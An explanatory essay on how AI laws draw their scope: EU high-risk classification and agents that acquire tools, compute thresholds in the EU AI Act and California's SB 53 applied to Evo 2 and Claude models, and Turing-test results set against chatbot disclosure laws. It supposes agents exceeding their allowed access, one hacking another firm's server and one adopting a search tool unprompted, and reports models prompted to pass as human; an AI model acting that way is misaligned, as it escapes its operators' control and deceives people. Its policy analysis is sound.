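The Act's main duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider describes in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that a general-purpose agent's use is hard to determine in advance, so agents with serious effects could fall outside these duties.

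In May 2026, the European Commission proposed a partial answer in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under these guidelines, which are also not binding, a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, keeping a person involved in the decision does not change a system's classification either.

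Even a strict reading of intended purpose won't cover a danger that Annex III doesn't list. Suppose a provider carefully excludes every listed use of its coding agent, but the agent uses its command-line access to break into another company's server. Annex III has no entry for hacking, and its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components used to run that infrastructure. Nannini and colleagues accordingly list transparency and product cybersecurity rules for coding agents, without classifying the agents as high-risk. The Act's rules for general-purpose models address cyberattacks, but they apply to the company that provides the model.

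The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by itself, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a new area would require amending the Act.

The high-risk duties have also not begun, and now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, instead of in August 2026 and August 2027. The amending law that set the new dates took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments to Article 3 begin at point 14, so the definition of an AI system is unchanged. An agent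 that ranks job applicants today is therefore an AI system with a listed use, but its provider does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### An agent that gains a new tool

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this approach assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party's responsibilities are clear. Agents fit these assumptions poorly because their risks depend on their tools and permissions, which can change from week to week.

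Suppose in 2028 a software company sells a retailer an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants for shop jobs. Recruitment is a listed use, so the company has assessed the agent. Months later, the agent gains a tool for searching applicants' social media accounts.

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if it comes after the sale, was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the change creates a "new" AI system in law.

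The result depends on how the agent got the tool.

**The company planned the change.** If the original assessment covered social media searches, adding them later does not require another assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a similar rule for systems that continue to learn, under which changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Providers therefore have a reason to include many possible changes in the first assessment.

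**The company adds the tool without having planned to.** The rankings now draw on data that nobody tested for accuracy or bias. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, says that a change can affect compliance if, for example, it adds external tools that let a system act more autonomously. The company would probably need a new assessment, but EU product guidance would let it skip tests on the parts that the tool doesn't affect.

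If the retailer adds it and the modification is substantial, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified system. The retailer then has to assess an agent whose underlying model it may know little about.

**The agent finds the search tool.** The retailer has given the agent access to a catalogue of online services, and the agent starts using the search tool without being told to. Article 3(23) does not require that a person make the change, so this may still be a substantial modification. But Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to whoever makes the modification, and here no person did. The software company can blame the permissions the retailer granted, and the retailer can answer that it used the product as sold.

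CERRE finds a related problem with agents that were not initially high-risk. Article 25 also covers anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, but CERRE considers this rule "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. A general office assistant has no original assessment to compare with its new activities. Apple and Microsoft supported the series that includes CERRE's paper, and such companies would benefit from a narrow reading of these duties, but on this point CERRE asks for clearer guidance and does not propose an exemption.

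The Act covers changes after sale. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks continuously, monitor their products and report serious incidents, and authorities can order a recall. The Act also has rules on modification because products change, so Osmond and Jego go too far when they call the static intended purpose its "foundational flaw". *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) makes a narrower and fairer criticism, that the Act does not set the level of confidence a conformity assessment must provide or the share of certified systems that may turn out to be unacceptable.

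Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that view, no company could lawfully sell the agent that finds its own tools, so the law has less of a gap here. They advise providers to list all of an agent's actions and connected systems, and to use controls outside the model to limit its privileges. If the retailer's agent could use only tools on an approved list, someone would have to decide to add each new one, and the ordinary rules on modification would work again.

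An approved list would not solve problems that arise between systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider of the scoring system releases a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The risk to patients has changed even if neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

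Article 3(1) doesn't compare AI systems with people, so removing a human comparison would close none of these gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty with agents to rules built around discrete technical artefacts. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which works best for things like lifts and toys that change little after they are sold. For agents that gain tools, a comparison with people might help, since an employer knows that a check at hiring does not cover every key and password an employee later receives. It would help less in the hospital example, where the danger comes from the connection between two systems and can arise even when both work correctly.

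## Generality and computing thresholds, and biological design models

Recent laws identify the most powerful AI models by how many tasks they can do and how much computing their developers used to train them, without reference to people. The EU applies both criteria in a part of the AI Act that deals with models rather than finished systems, and California applies both in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. A model that writes DNA falls outside SB 53 and probably outside the EU's rules. SB 53 may also not cover most of the language models that Anthropic released in 2026.

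Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, so a threshold of 10^25 operations is a hundred times as high as one of 10^23.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many applications. Its provider must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models.

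Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable values) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

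The test is only indicative. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech. It produces text and is well over the threshold, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it can do little else. A model that fails the test can still qualify if it is general.

Article 51 sets a higher tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard of comparison is other machines. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model trained with fewer operations, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to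 tools and number of users. Providers in this tier must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Cavello and colleagues say the EU's approach is meant to capture specific major companies. They compare it to the Digital Services Act, which identifies the largest online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users. On their account, the number of operations is partly a way to identify companies with the money to train very large models.

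### Frontier models in California

SB 53 uses the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford coined in 2021. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

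The developer of a frontier model must publish a report about it on release and tell the state about certain serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing the bill shortly before it passed, lists their exclusion among the changes the sponsors had accepted to meet opponents' concerns. The law now only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving those models. Legislators had seen that smaller models might matter before they left them out.

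The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws. One of the main differences between such laws is the size of model they cover. The Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that US bills often set a high training threshold.

### Is breadth a human yardstick?

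People are the most familiar example of a mind that can do many different tasks. If legislators judge a model's breadth by the range of things a person can do, then "generality" is an implicit comparison with humans.

The main reason for regulating general models, though, is that their uses and harms are hard to foresee, and this is a good reason for extra rules whether or not the models resemble people. Cavello and colleagues compare a narrow model to a calculator, whose maker knows what customers will do with it, and a general model to a computer, whose maker can't foresee most of its uses or harms.

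It is harder to avoid judging a model by human standards when someone has to count its tasks. One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. The model reads and writes DNA. It can flag mutations likely to cause disease, help to locate genes in a newly sequenced organism, and propose new sequences. A geneticist might call these distinct tasks, while someone whose list of tasks begins with translation, summaries and computer code might see only the single task of handling DNA. Article 3(63) has no rule for how finely to divide tasks.

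The Commission's working test favours the second view because it requires language, images or video, the media in which people communicate. The Commission argues that models use language to store knowledge and to reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This is plausible for today's models, since a language model can draft a contract and correct a program, and Evo 2 can do neither. But the test measures breadth mainly across activities that people carry out in words and pictures, so a model could be very versatile in chemistry or genetics and still fail it. The comparison with humans is weak and indirect, and it comes from non-binding guidance rather than the Act.

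### Applying the thresholds to Evo 2

A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training compute as six operations per parameter for every token, or unit of data, that it trains on. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into computing the model's prediction, and the other four go into calculating how to adjust the parameters.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) describe the largest version of the model in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA:

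6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

The rule was devised for a different type of neural network, so the resulting estimate is approximate. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to move Evo 2 across any of these thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold | Evo 2's compute | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 (indicative) | 22 times over | Language, image or video output; generality | Probably not covered |
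| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | Less than a quarter | Must be a general-purpose model | Not presumed |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 | About 1/45 | Broad data, general output, many tasks | Not covered |
| US order 14110 (revoked) | 10^23 for biological models | 22 times over | Mainly biological sequence data | Would have been covered |

In the EU, Evo 2 is well above the lower compute threshold but fails the test in the Commission's guidance because its output is DNA. Its developers still could not be certain that the Act excludes it, because the earlier wording of Recital 98 suggests that it is a general-purpose model. The recital treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning that the data itself supplies the right answers. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned by predicting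 the next letter of DNA.

Another possible obstacle is the Act's exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption may fit the Arc Institute's release of Evo 2, but Nvidia also offers the model on a commercial platform for drug discovery, which makes it harder to argue that the model is solely for research.

If Evo 2 counted as a general-purpose model, the Commission could consider placing it in the systemic-risk tier despite its modest compute. Annex XIII gives "biological sequences" as an example of the inputs and outputs to take into account, so its drafters evidently had models like this one in mind. But the annex applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose.

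California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations is enough by itself to exclude Evo 2. Without the threshold, the law might still not cover the model, because a system that produces only DNA arguably lacks "generality of output". A successor trained with fifty times as much compute could therefore exceed the threshold and still not count as a frontier model.

The Commission's test excludes Evo 2 partly because its list of accepted outputs includes only human media. If the test accepted any kind of output, Evo 2 would pass. SB 53 has no such list, and its computing threshold would exclude Evo 2 however anyone defined generality.

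### What biological design models have done

Whether these exclusions matter depends on what such models can do. Two studies from 2025 give some idea.

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these differed considerably from any known natural virus, and a mixture of them overcame bacterial resistance to the natural phage on which the designs were based. Such phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

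The result shows that a model with no general intelligence can write a working genome, but not that one could design a virus dangerous to people. The team started from a very small, well-studied phage that infects only bacteria, and most of the designs failed. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data.

The other study tested a safeguard, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether a customer has asked for part of something dangerous. The software mostly compares orders with known sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could escape detection. They told the software's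 makers before publishing, and the updated tools caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their function.

The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. But the study identifies a risk with no close human counterpart, because the screening relied on dangerous proteins resembling those already on record, and a design model can produce thousands of unfamiliar versions.

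These findings also give a reason to regulate DNA orders instead of the models. A designed sequence can't harm anyone until someone makes it, there are fewer DNA manufacturers than users of open models, and the fix in the *Science* study was made on the manufacturers' side. Licensing rules for models would mostly burden universities and small companies doing useful work. But screening can only stop customers who buy from companies that screen, and it has already needed one urgent update.

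### A separate threshold for biology

The United States briefly had a rule aimed at these models. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked a month before Evo 2's release, required companies to tell the government about the training, security and testing of their most powerful models. Until officials chose a better definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a model trained only on DNA or proteins can become very good at biology with far less computing than a language model.

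The order's definition was partly based on technique, since it depended on the type of training data. It identified an unfamiliar kind of system without requiring the system to be general or human-like.

A developer could have avoided the order's threshold for biological models by mixing in enough ordinary text that biological sequences were no longer the main part of the training data. The threshold, 10^23 operations, was also arguably too high. Evo 1, an earlier model that the phage team also used, has seven billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That works out at roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. A threshold low enough to include Evo 1 would also have included many more academic projects, most of them harmless.

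The frontier measures of 2026 have not clearly restored this kind of rule. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing models for cyber capabilities. In November, California published recommendations for strengthening its law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors, but no threshold for biological models. It also proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that would cover the developer of a DNA model regardless of how much compute the model used, though a bill would have to specify whether a non-profit institute counts as an AI company.

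SB 53 includes help with biological weapons among its catastrophic risks, but only when the help comes from a frontier model. This restriction makes sense if the main worry is a chatbot that guides an untrained person through each step, since Evo 2 can't explain anything. It makes less sense if the worry is a skilled user who needs only the design. A general-purpose agent could also operate a biological model for an unskilled user, and the law would then cover at most the agent's part of the work.

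### Capable models below 10^26 operations

Evo 2 is small by the standards of these laws because it is narrow. A general model can also fall below a threshold because its developer trains it more efficiently.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that had advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less". It adds that, according to a clarification on social media, the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

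SB 53 counts operations in a similar way, adding those used in the original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Anthropic's count matches the statute's, most Claude models of 2026 are not frontier models under the California law. Anthropic would not have to publish the reports SB 53 requires for them, or tell the state about incidents involving them, however capable they are.

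Anthropic might still be a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having exceeded 10^26. The law's duties would then apply to those models and to the company's plan for managing their risks, but not to the smaller models, which may have more users. Anthropic, which supported the bill, could still publish the same information voluntarily.

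Counting operations cumulatively produces some odd results. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 8.5 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. Six months later, the developer trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases it as a new version. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so the law applies. If the developer had instead used better methods to train a new model from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations, the count would have restarted at zero and the law would not apply, even if the new model was stronger.

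Other differences in counting could also change a model's status:

- **Precision.** SB 53 counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Nesov notes that chips usually perform about twice as many operations at the lower precision, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different totals.
- **Help from other models.** A developer can train a small model on text that a larger one has written. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the operations spent on generating such data. SB 53 doesn't mention them, although its wording may leave room to include them.

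The same disclosure has a milder effect in Europe. A model trained with 8.5 × 10^25 operations is at more than eight times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model would avoid that presumption only if it were trained with less than a tenth of California's figure, and the Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII.

Better training methods reduce the computing needed for any given level of ability, so a developer could build a highly capable model without crossing SB 53's threshold. Nesov illustrates this with guessed numbers. If one of Anthropic's strongest models originally took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. The new model would not be a frontier model, because the law requires more than 10^26. More models could also cross the threshold as computing advances, which might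 extend the law to smaller developers, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned when SB 53 was new.

This gap arises because the threshold measures the computation used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Comparing AI with people does not cause it. A rule based on expert-level performance, which does make that comparison, would treat two equally capable models alike no matter how many operations it took to train each one.

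### The case for counting operations

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, while a capability test can't be run until there is a model. The calculation is short, and companies and regulators will get much the same answer if they agree on what to include. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, then use tests of those models to determine what precautions developers must take.

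California's legislature evidently valued these qualities. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider in its annual review of the definition of a frontier model. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but verification is more doubtful, at least for people without access to a company's records. Nesov estimated that one series of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then cut the estimate to roughly a quarter of that after Anthropic's disclosure. A regulator with access to the records would be able to verify the figure more reliably.

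Missing models is a more serious problem for a filter than catching too many, because later tests can clear models caught unnecessarily, but nobody has to test the ones it misses. Lowering California's threshold to the EU's 10^25 would probably cover most of the Claude models, though it would also burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless. It would not cover Evo 2. A threshold low enough for Evo 2 would cover a great many ordinary language models, so a separate, lower threshold for biological models, as in the revoked order, is better.

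Companies are also considering measures that track ability more closely. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in method. But it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as coding and solving scientific problems, and Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It also wouldn't help with Evo 2, because a score for predicting DNA can't be compared with a score for predicting English.

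The thresholds will need frequent revision whatever they measure. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which the Parliament and Council may block. An earlier version of California's bill gave the Attorney General a comparable power to adjust which developers it covered, but the legislature removed that power in the same round of compromises that excluded smaller models. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

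## The Turing test and laws on machines that pass for people

Compute thresholds apply to a model whether or not it resembles a person. A machine passes the Turing test only if people mistake it for a human, and several chatbot laws now have similar triggers. The test is a poor measure of intelligence and an even worse measure of danger. Human-likeness is a more suitable criterion in the chatbot laws because they mainly address deception and emotional dependence, which a machine can cause by seeming human.

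### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most later versions, a person and a machine each claim to be the human.

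Typing hides voices and appearance, so the interrogator can judge only by the answers. The questions can be about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but a machine that always answered instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine.

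Passing the Turing test was meant to be enough to show that a machine could think, but failing it would not show that the machine couldn't. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He considered this a very strong objection, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine passed. He therefore knew that the test could miss a capable machine that was unlike people.

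Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is part of the prediction, though people often take it for the test's pass mark. A machine could fulfil the prediction by fooling the interrogator only three times in ten.

### Is imitation the right standard?

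The psychologist Robert French agreed that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but doubted that anything that hadn't lived as a human could pass. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), he imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to say a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Their test rightly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it would also reject helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds.

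French's argument depends on "subcognitive" questions, which reveal associations that people form without noticing. Before the game, the interrogator asks a sample of people to rate invented names from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal because it brings to mind words like "ugh" and "blob". "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly". The interrogator then puts the same questions to both players and decides that the player whose ratings are closer to the sample's average is the human. French thought a computer could not acquire these associations without experiences such as falling off a bicycle or tasting strawberries. Banning such questions wouldn't help, since even a plain question, such as how well a purse would serve as a weapon, depends on the same kind of association.

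In 2001, Turney argued that a simple program could find human-like answers by counting how often words appear together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed even on easy examples. Language models have since learned from far more text by much better methods, so French's claim that a machine needs human experience is now harder to defend, though his point about seagulls doesn't depend on that claim.

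Imitation may also be the wrong goal for research. Hayes and Ford objected in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that the game rewards the wrong skills. A machine has to hide any talent that people lack and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine, so researchers would end up building "an artificial con artist". The winner of one contest, the Loebner competition, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human speed. Some judges in the same contest took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs.

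Hayes and Ford also considered the game a badly designed experiment, because a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, and a cleverer judge might have found one. They argued that many programs are useful because they are unlike people, and compared disguising such a program as a human to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. *What Is AI?*, the opening of Russell and Norvig's textbook, also makes a comparison with aircraft. Engineers learned to build them by studying aerodynamics, and never aimed for machines that "fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons".

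These objections are about intelligence, but they apply at least as strongly to safety. A helicopter would fail the seagull test but can still crash into a house. Similarly, an AI agent that can break into a power company's network may be bad at small talk. A regulator who waited for a machine to pass the Turing test could therefore overlook dangerous machines that fail it.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

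Machines have now passed a standard version of the test. Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025 and published *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* in 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted on a split screen with the witness and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one was human.

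Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, a keyword-spotting program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

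| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators did no better than chance. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is strong, because its score with the persona prompt was well above 50% in both groups. This answers Hayes and Ford's complaint about experiments that only fail to find a difference. Interrogators did respond to a difference, but it led them to choose the machine as the human more often than not. The evidence for LLaMa 3.1 is weaker, because the undergraduates' 45% comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%.

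Removing the persona from GPT-4.5's prompt halved its score. GPT-4o was tested only with the minimal prompt, so its 21% doesn't show that it couldn't pass for a person. In an earlier test that Jones and Bergen cite, in which each interrogator spoke to a single partner, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators chose as the human 59% of the time. They chose LLaMa 3.1 56% of the time and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time did not help people spot the language models, though none of the three studies paid interrogators for being right or recruited experts.

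Tests with a single partner have had more mixed results. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. *Who are you?* cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players correctly identified the bot in 60% of the games against bots. That is better than guessing, but a fraudster who sends thousands of messages could succeed by fooling a much smaller share of people.

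### What ELIZA's score says about the test

ELIZA's low score supports the experiment's main result. If interrogators had simply guessed, ELIZA would have scored about 50%. Guessing also can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because it would pull every score towards 50%.

But ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a model that can write working software and explain a contract. Even GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. A measure of intelligence that can't separate these systems is not much use. According to Jones and Bergen, some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive, but many chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

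The interrogators' methods also suggest that they weren't testing intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance had become a sign that a witness was human, and verdicts based on it were among the most accurate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

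Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing about subjects such as love and weather. This counts against French's argument in practice. But French's full method compares answers with those of a sample of people questioned in advance. It is more demanding than anything these interrogators tried, and the models might still fail it.

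If the test measures how well a machine matches people's expectations of a human, it is a reasonable guide to whether the machine could deceive a stranger online, but a poor guide to whether it can design a virus or break into a network. Jones and Bergen warn of "counterfeit people", systems that could stand in for strangers, colleagues or romantic partners without anyone noticing. They also found that interrogators who knew more about language models or frequently used chatbots were no more accurate than others, so public familiarity with AI may not offer much protection.

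### Four laws and two machines

At least four laws now apply to machines that people might mistake for, or treat as, another person. They include two from California, the 2018 bot law (SB 1001) and the 2025 companion chatbot law (SB 243).

| Law | In force since | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | July 2019 | Using a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" |
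| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | A reasonable person would be "misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human" |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | A system "intended to interact directly with natural persons", unless its nature is "obvious" |
| China, measures on human-like interactive services | July 2026 | Sustained emotional interaction that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating |

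Two imaginary products show how these triggers differ. One is a companion chatbot that remembers a user's worries, asks about them the next day and says it missed the user. The other is a purchasing agent that keeps an office stocked with paper and printer ink. It compares prices, fills in the shops' order forms and pays by card, but never sends anyone a message.

**SB 1001** applies under the narrowest conditions. The person using the bot must intend to hide that it is artificial in order to deceive someone about the content of the communication, and the purpose must be to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure removes liability under this law. The law therefore does not cover a companion chatbot that pretends to be human only to keep a lonely user company. It could apply if its operator had the chatbot pose as a woman in Ohio who needed the user to buy a premium subscription.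 The purchasing agent might count as a bot, since the law's definition covers automated accounts, but an ordinary order for printer ink involves no such deception.

**SB 243** compares the machine with people twice. It covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, which describes the companion well. It also requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If the app makes plain throughout that the companion is artificial, the company may not need to give that notice, but it must still maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The purchasing agent meets no one's social needs, and the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a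 business's operations.

**Article 50** applies more widely, because it requires neither an intention to deceive nor emotional content. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The interrogators in San Diego knew that one of their two partners was a machine and still often chose wrongly, so a provider can't safely assume that conversation alone makes it obvious, though a prominent label in the app might. The purchasing agent's user already knows it is AI, and an automated checkout involves no person who would need to be told. But if its developer adds a feature that emails sellers to ask for discounts, the sellers' staff would be interacting with an AI system and would have to be told.

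**China's measures** come closest to regulating attachment itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other central government bodies issued them in April 2026. They cover services offered to the public that provide "sustained emotional interaction in a human-like manner" (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The draft's scope was less clear, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the rules' impact would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

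The measures clearly cover the companion. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the measures, the companion's provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. The provider may not make replacing human contact or encouraging dependence a goal of the service, or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone's life or health has suffered, but regulators can also order the service to stop.

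The purchasing agent falls outside the measures because it offers no emotional interaction. This exclusion seems deliberate. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* treats autonomous agents and human-like services as separate subjects on which China's earlier regulations gave only limited guidance.

### When resemblance is the hazard

Weitzel's objection that likeness to people is a poor proxy for power hardly applies to these four laws, because the resemblance is itself part of the danger. A user who confides in a stranger, or sends one money, does so partly because the stranger seems to be a person.

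Replacing the comparison to a person with a neutral phrase would make the laws worse. If SB 243 required a notice from every automated system that sends messages, it would cover weather alerts and parking receipts, which nobody thinks a person wrote, and would protect users of companion chatbots no better. Users who see the same notice everywhere might also stop reading it.

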